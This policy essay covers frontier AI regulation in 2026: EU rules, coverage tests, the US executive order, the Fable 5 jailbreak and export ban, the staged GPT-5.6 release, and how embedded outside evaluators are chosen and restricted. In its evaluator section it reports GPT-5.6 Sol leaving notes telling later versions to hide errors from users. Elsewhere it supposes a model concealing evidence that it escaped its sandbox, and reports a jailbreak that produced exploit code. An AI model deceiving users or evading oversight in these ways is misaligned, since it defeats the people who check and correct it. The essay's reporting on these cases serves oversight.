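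Signatories can also influence how officials read the code, through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports on the taskforce's meeting of July 17, 2026. The AI Office said at the meeting that evidence of how people use a model can be used to assess its risks. It also said that only in exceptional circumstances, and with strict proof, may companies excuse a risk because it adds little to existing dangers. In this case, a forum of companies and officials produced a stricter reading much faster than a redraft would have. The office published its account of the meeting 17 days later.

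### Which developers the rules cover

Like California, the EU starts from training compute, but its threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. In August 2025, Farrell and Emborg cited an estimate that 11 developers worldwide had such models. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

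That power to designate is useful because even the EU's lower threshold misses some strong models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The rules also leave a gap for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on that developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less compute.

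California and New York add a revenue test, which spares startups the heavier duties. But a company can build a dangerous model before it has any revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without releasing a product.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover companies, using a test such as annual spending on AI research and development or on computing. Such a test would include a well-funded company with no sales. More fundamentally, they argue that some of the danger comes from how a developer runs its business rather than from any particular model. For example, an insider might sabotage a system that monitors safety, or a developer might handle a new training method carelessly. They point out that American law already regulates firms in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

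They also reject governing frontier AI mainly through rules on specific uses, such as a law on AI in hiring. Those rules spread compliance costs across everyone who uses the technology and can discourage adoption. Supervision of the company as a whole could still include some requirements for particular models.

A small company that finds a cheaper way to build a powerful model would escape a spending test, at least at first. A carmaker might exceed the same test by working on self-driving vehicles, so the law would need to distinguish frontier work from other AI work, which brings back part of the problem of defining a frontier model. Developers could also avoid the test by splitting their spending among affiliates, unless the law counted the affiliates together. Duties placed on a company also would not bind other people who download its model's weights.

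OpenAI wants coverage to depend on what a model can do. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued in September 2026 against tying the rules to company size. A capability test targets the danger directly, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests shows that testing may not settle the question. OpenAI also said the rules should apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, so in practice its list might look much like Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

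Critics close to the White House say that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Exempting companies below a size threshold partly addresses this concern, although a company about to cross the threshold would face a sudden increase in costs.

The tests work best together. A company test suits duties that apply all the time, such as protecting model weights and reporting incidents. Capability tests can then identify the models that need closer examination. A regulator would also need the power to designate a small developer that has built something unusually dangerous.

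### OpenAI's preferred arrangement

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for a federal law, starts from the principle that democratic governments should decide the rules, "not private companies acting alone". It proposes that Congress base the law on those of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because the states develop the law before the federal government adopts it.

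CAISI, the federal testing center, would write standards and certify outside assessors. Once it had enough staff and expertise, it would also evaluate the most capable models before public release. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks and decide what to release, and the large ones would hire an independent auditor every year.

CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. That protects developers from agency delays, but a president or Congress could weaken the reviews by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law.

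The blueprint goes beyond the state laws in some ways. Certified assessors would periodically examine the most capable developers' internal use of their models and their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI also says developers should not get blanket protection from liability.

In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is mostly management-based regulation with a government test added, but the regulator cannot send back a weak framework. Fatima Faisal Khan makes a related point in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that shares the blueprint's title. She contrasts the blueprint with a framework under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its evaluation.

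Ball, on the other hand, called the proposal reasonable. He thought that testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, was the way to stop evaluations from turning into a licensing system. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes this reaction and says that the document greatly exceeded his own expectations. He could imagine accepting a deal along these lines but had several worries:

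- Fines of about a million dollars are too small to change how a large developer behaves.
- The federal government might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively.
- Congress would probably water down state laws that he already considers weak.
- If Congress preempted the states and then never acted again, nobody could fill the gaps.

The last of these is the most serious, because the states would give up their power immediately, while CAISI's mandatory evaluations would begin only when the agency was ready.

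Others doubt OpenAI's motives. Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the company's president helps fund a super PAC (a political group that can spend without limit) that wants a national framework to override state AI laws. She concludes that the constant in the company's positions is "who holds the pen", meaning who writes the rules.

OpenAI's later conduct only partly fits that reading. On September 9 it asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before adjourning in December. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the company also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and promised to keep backing state legislation until Congress acted. A company that only wanted to avoid state rules probably wouldn't do this, although stronger state laws also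 suit a plan in which Congress copies them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests. A gate could mean a veto over the release, or only a requirement that the evaluation come first, as in the June blueprint.

Under the blueprint, policymakers, industry and technical experts would work out the details together. That part of the blueprint doesn't mention public-interest groups, so the people at risk would depend on officials to represent them, as they mostly did in the EU's developer workshops.

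### A short decision procedure

1. Decide whether officials can measure the result they want before anyone gets hurt. If they can, put a target in the law and let developers, or licensed private regulators, find ways to meet it.
2. If they can't, ask whether they have the staff and access to judge a developer's own rules. If they do, make those rules subject to approval.
3. If officials can do neither, require developers to publish a plan and follow it, and start paying for the staff who could later approve it.
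4. Negotiate a code when developers need a common method or the statute is vague, but only if a law also binds the companies that refuse to sign.
5. Let public-interest groups see the evidence and join the talks while the text can still change. Publish minutes of any separate meetings with developers and a reason for each major revision.
6. Use company spending to decide who has general duties and capability tests to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Let the regulator add a developer that the spending test misses.

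## Standing release rules or case-by-case government review

Under a standing release rule, any developer that meets published conditions can release its model. Under case-by-case review, officials decide whether each model can be released. Either approach can include pre-release review, in which a government examines a model before the developer makes it widely available. In June 2026, American officials began judging models one at a time, days after the president signed an order making review voluntary.

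### The order of June 2, 2026

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a testing system within 60 days. They had to consult several others, including the national cyber director and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute.

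The system has two parts. The first is a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second is the voluntary framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access. Developers can also use the framework to ask whether a model in development is covered, and to work with officials on choosing the trusted partners who get the model next. A&O Shearman notes that the order has no criteria for choosing these partners.

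Earlier drafts had a 90-day window. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because developers could now take part without delaying a release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes him saying that the framework is only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and that the 30 days are calendar days, but neither point is in the order.

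The order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only what agencies can do under the order's own section on frontier models. It leaves their existing powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no right that a company can enforce in court.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST, was already testing AI models for the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these voluntary tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The order's classified process covers only cyber capabilities, and the order never mentions CAISI.

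### How Fable 5 went off sale and came back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells its models, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of their report.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic did not take a request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials had reportedly made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order. A source close to Anthropic said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused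 to fix anything. The source said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

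The seriousness of the jailbreak is still in dispute. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company tested eight other models, including older and smaller ones of its own, and all eight produced the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this version, but it is specific enough for someone else to check, unlike the officials' version.

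Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable was available again the next day.

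The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, which went beyond the filter: expanded early government access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. That description is too vague for another developer to prepare for the test.

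### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit the initial release to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

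OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government approved these companies. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), says only that their participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI said it was acting voluntarily but that a staggered release was not its preferred method.

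CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the term "green light" in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

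### Licensing without published requirements

Dean Ball, who had worked on the administration's AI Action Plan as a White House staffer, argued in late June that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. His essay *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional, opens by stating that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which implies a tie to OpenAI, one of the two companies affected.

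Ball mainly objected that nobody, including the officials granting licenses, knew what a developer had to do to get one. He also objected to the delays. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and they need large numbers of real users to learn which safeguards work. He expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard.

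That prediction was too pessimistic, since officials dropped their objections to both models within about two weeks without publishing any standard. The complaint itself was more accurate, because Anthropic and OpenAI found out what would satisfy the government by negotiating with it, and a third developer could learn little from the result.

The government had reasons to hurry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak had given Fable's users those abilities, waiting a week for a hearing could have been disastrous. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials worried about attacks on critical public and military infrastructure, and wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile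 governments could get access. Ball accepts that such concerns are legitimate.

Some secrecy is justified too, because a published jailbreak shows people how to bypass a model's safeguards, and developers could train their models to pass a published test. These are reasons to keep the jailbreak and the test questions from the public, but they don't explain why Anthropic, which had to repair the fault, got so little in writing, or why the standard for passing should be secret.

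Ostrom's distinction between written rules and rules-in-use fits these weeks well. Review was voluntary under the written rules, yet officials decided when GPT-5.6 could move beyond its first customers, a step the order doesn't cover. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen Commerce force a competitor's product off the market. The White House official's claim that release decisions rest entirely with companies was formally true of OpenAI, though it had not been true of Anthropic in June.

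The written rules were also unfinished in June, because the framework wasn't due until August 1. That was a reasonable excuse for improvising then, but it no longer applied once the government had finished the framework and kept it secret.

### What a fair standing rule would contain

A standing rule needs published criteria so that developers can fix problems before they submit a model. The criteria can be public even if the test questions are secret. Anthropic's draft scale for judging jailbreaks could supply part of them. It rates how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first factor if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials would need to run those tests themselves, since the scale would be used to judge Anthropic along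 with other developers.

Case-by-case review also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the government misses it. American merger law has both. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, then can go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

The third requirement is written reasons, so that the developer can respond and other developers can learn what the criteria mean. Classified evidence makes giving reasons harder but not impossible. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

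Finally, developers should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the decision. The appeal has to be quick, because winning after six months helps little when a model is outdated by then. Anthropic probably had no such appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for the Commerce Department's export controls, exempts those controls from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court.

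### One release under both procedures

Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at hacking and wants to release it in 30 days. The standing rule has the four features above, plus an emergency power to suspend a model for seven days. The other column is based on the events of June and July.

| Day | Standing rule | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits the model, its safeguards and its test results, and a 30-day clock starts | The developer demonstrates the model; officials set no deadline |
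| 5 | The agency confirms that the model is above the published threshold | Several offices take an interest, and the developer is unsure which will decide |
| 20 | Testers find a jailbreak and send the developer a written account | Testers find the same jailbreak, and officials raise it by phone |
| 25 | The developer fixes it and the testers try again | Officials ask for a first release to 20 approved customers |
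| 30 | The agency clears the model in writing, and general release begins | The limited release begins |
| 43 | The model has been on sale for 13 days | Officials drop their objection, and general release begins |
| 50 | A customer reports a new jailbreak; the agency suspends the model and gives the developer its evidence | A customer reports the same jailbreak; a letter that evening takes the model off sale |
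| 57 | The suspension ends unless an appeal panel extends it | Talks continue |
| 68 | The model has been back on sale for 11 days | The government lifts the ban after the developer adds a filter and makes several promises |

The standing rule is faster in this example partly because of the assumption that the agency can meet its deadlines. If the agency has too few testers, it won't finish by day 30. If the law requires approval, the staff shortage then keeps the model off the market. Otherwise, the model goes on sale before testing is finished.

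A standing rule also fails when its criteria don't cover the danger. Suppose the criteria cover only hacking and weapons, and on day 20 the testers notice the model hiding evidence that it has left its sandbox. The agency would have to clear the model or stretch a criterion to stop it. Officials working case by case could refuse release. To fix this, the rule could let a senior official refuse on an unlisted ground for a few weeks, provided the agency then publishes the ground and applies it to everyone.

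Case-by-case review goes wrong earlier. The developer could have fixed the first jailbreak before day 0 if it had known what officials would test. On day 25 someone picks 20 customers without criteria, which hurts their competitors. The response on day 50 depends on which company calls which official. The same flaw in a less prominent developer's model might get no response, so this approach isn't reliably safer either.

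A standing rule with a short emergency power is the better design, but only with an agency that can do the testing.

### Federal testing at the end of 2026

The White House finished its framework on schedule and presented it to selected companies on August 4. Axios reported that companies had commented on a draft but could not scan or photograph the final version, so they were relying on memory. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), clearly defines neither phrase. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

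CAISI, whose tests preceded the return of Fable and the general release of GPT-5.6, is struggling. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials say the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicize the findings, while others think it could bring the center more money and attention. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in November it still had no permanent director.

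It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If five developers each submitted four models a year, spending $500,000 on each review would use its entire budget.

The bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10 would replace voluntary review with a standing rule. Commerce would write the regulations and the NSA would do the reviews, so they would not depend on CAISI's small budget. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could deploy it if the government missed the deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government.

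## Choosing, paying and admitting outside evaluators

Gottheimer's bill would have government staff do the reviews, but in autumn 2026 developers were already bringing private evaluators into their companies. No American law gives these evaluators a right to enter, so each negotiates terms with the company it will assess. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

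Anthropic settled its terms first. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, the company said it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. The team has six people. OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different job:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could covertly work against their developers.
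- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It has also preliminarily agreed to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside a model as it computes, will help monitor and debug training runs.

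ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. Altman's September pledge of employee-like access was more demanding.

### Who chooses and who pays

Both developers picked their own evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets this standard more clearly than Faculty, the Accenture AI business that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture is far too big to depend on that income, but the partnership gives it a reason not to embarrass Anthropic.

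Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can also screen individual Transluce staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those are ordinary grounds, though a company could interpret them broadly to keep out a researcher it finds difficult.

Goodfire's role looks the least like an outside check. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this resembles contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should probably treat it as consulting.

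METR and Transluce take no fees from the developers they assess. Donations fund METR, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but developers give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace.

An evaluator that refuses a company's fees avoids one conflict of interest but still has another, because it needs the company to invite it back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

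METR's record suggests that evaluators don't always yield to this pressure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator has. But METR is the best-known organization in a small field, and a developer could drop a newer evaluator with much less embarrassment.

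Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She thinks companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed this idea.

### What evaluators can see

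METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to NDTV, the team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to a shorter Reuters story on CNA, these are instead things Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. The difference matters most for architecture, the design of the model. Developers catch some misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. If a new design let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, an evaluator who couldn't see the architecture might find out late.

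OpenAI decides access according to what it thinks each assessment needs. The materials can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Apollo's access covers four agreed claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke them to try.
3. They have not tried during internal use.
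4. If a model did reason its way toward such an attempt, the reasoning would be detectable.

These are sensible things to check at OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company found while training GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had begun leaving instructions for later versions of itself, advising them to hide errors from users. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information could be unfavorable.

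Transluce will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides what to grant. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which puts some pressure on OpenAI to agree. Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

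METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within a single training run and on agreed terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed in October. METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's pledge, but it and Transluce plan to broaden access in early 2027, after the pilot. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking each developer to give several outside groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. Anthropic gives one group roughly this level of access, and the four groups that OpenAI admits get less.

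An evaluator with narrow access can still do good work on a known problem. Apollo can test whether a checkpoint sabotages its monitors without reading office chat. But a list of agreed claims written last spring might well have left out attacks like those of the summer, which both developers discovered only afterward.

### Whom they can talk to

Employees often know about problems before they show up in tests. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

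OpenAI selects the employees who can talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone who wasn't selected approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), so an employee can't raise a concern this way without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

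OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the list.

These restrictions look worse because OpenAI had just fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what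 its agents think.

Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an investigation had found a breach going beyond what the three described in their open letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns, and said they didn't think a public exchange over the details would help.

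Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, so it did not pull back entirely. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees don't know what they are allowed to share, and the safest course for them is to tell evaluators less.

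SB 53's ban on retaliation does little about this. It covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have the power to investigate or correct the danger, but not reports to outside evaluators. Adding registered evaluators to the list would be a small change and would give an employee in Korbak's position clearer legal footing.

### What they can publish, and who can cut it

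Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require cuts in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a cut as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. METR is in the highest of the three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing its findings.

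Accounts of OpenAI's agreements give different impressions of whether it can do the same. Mother Jones describes OpenAI as having the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The assessors' own announcements are more precise. According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, with a similar exception for non-public information, and can tell readers if the cuts made a meaningful difference.

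OpenAI therefore has no right to suppress a conclusion from Apollo or Transluce just because it is unfavorable. Two other terms could still keep such a finding from the public. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an unreleased model deceives its developers, its full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public version would omit the result. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

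Developers also want time to fix what evaluators find before it is published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include such a period. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about how managers make decisions.

METR's report on its work at Anthropic was heavily redacted. Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data over eleven weeks, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the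 figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing. But readers cannot check the reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

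Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster. He also said the study was separate from the embedded program. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study. The redaction categories agreed in October are narrower, so METR's later reports should include more of the evidence.

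Despite the redactions, METR published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also thought the public risk report understated how much development was accelerating. METR published these conclusions in the month Anthropic planned to go public.

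### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required its most polluting plants to hire certified private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the pollution board. The auditors mostly reported what their customers wanted. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit.

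Working with the board, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants to follow new rules for two years. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

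The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it didn't. Auditing firms that worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the rules mattered more than the auditors' character. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread among plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

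The researchers tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or repeat measurements. Frontier AI lacks several things that helped the package work in Gujarat.

| What the reform relied on | In Gujarat | At frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable standard | A legal limit on particulates in a chimney | No agreed unit for risks such as deception, and some older tests no longer measure risk well |
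| Enough auditors and firms | Hundreds of plants and a market of certified auditors | Five to ten American developers and a handful of specialist evaluators |
| Payment the auditor can't lose by being honest | A fixed fee from a central pool | Donations for some evaluators, but access still depends on the developer |
| Repeat checks | Engineers remeasured a sample of readings | METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier |
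| A regulator that gets the results | The pollution board received the reports and could order a plant to close | Developers' boards receive reports that the public can't see |

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Five companies could each contribute to a fund controlled by an agency or independent trustees, and the fund could pay for computing as well as salaries. Paying for computing would help with a problem specific to AI. Evaluators who use a developer's models for free to analyze data about that developer partly depend on the systems they are evaluating.

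Random assignment is harder because developers would object to giving their trade secrets to a stranger, and few evaluators can do every kind of assessment. An agency could keep a list of vetted evaluators for each subject, pick one at random, and limit how many years in a row the same group can assess a developer. Repeat checks need only a second team with access to a sample of the first team's evidence. For METR's November report, a second team could have examined the redacted data and published whether its estimate was similar.

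### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can happen when a company's own employees check its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all itself. Until the 2000s, the FAA appointed these employees individually. Under a system it approved for Boeing in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to company managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

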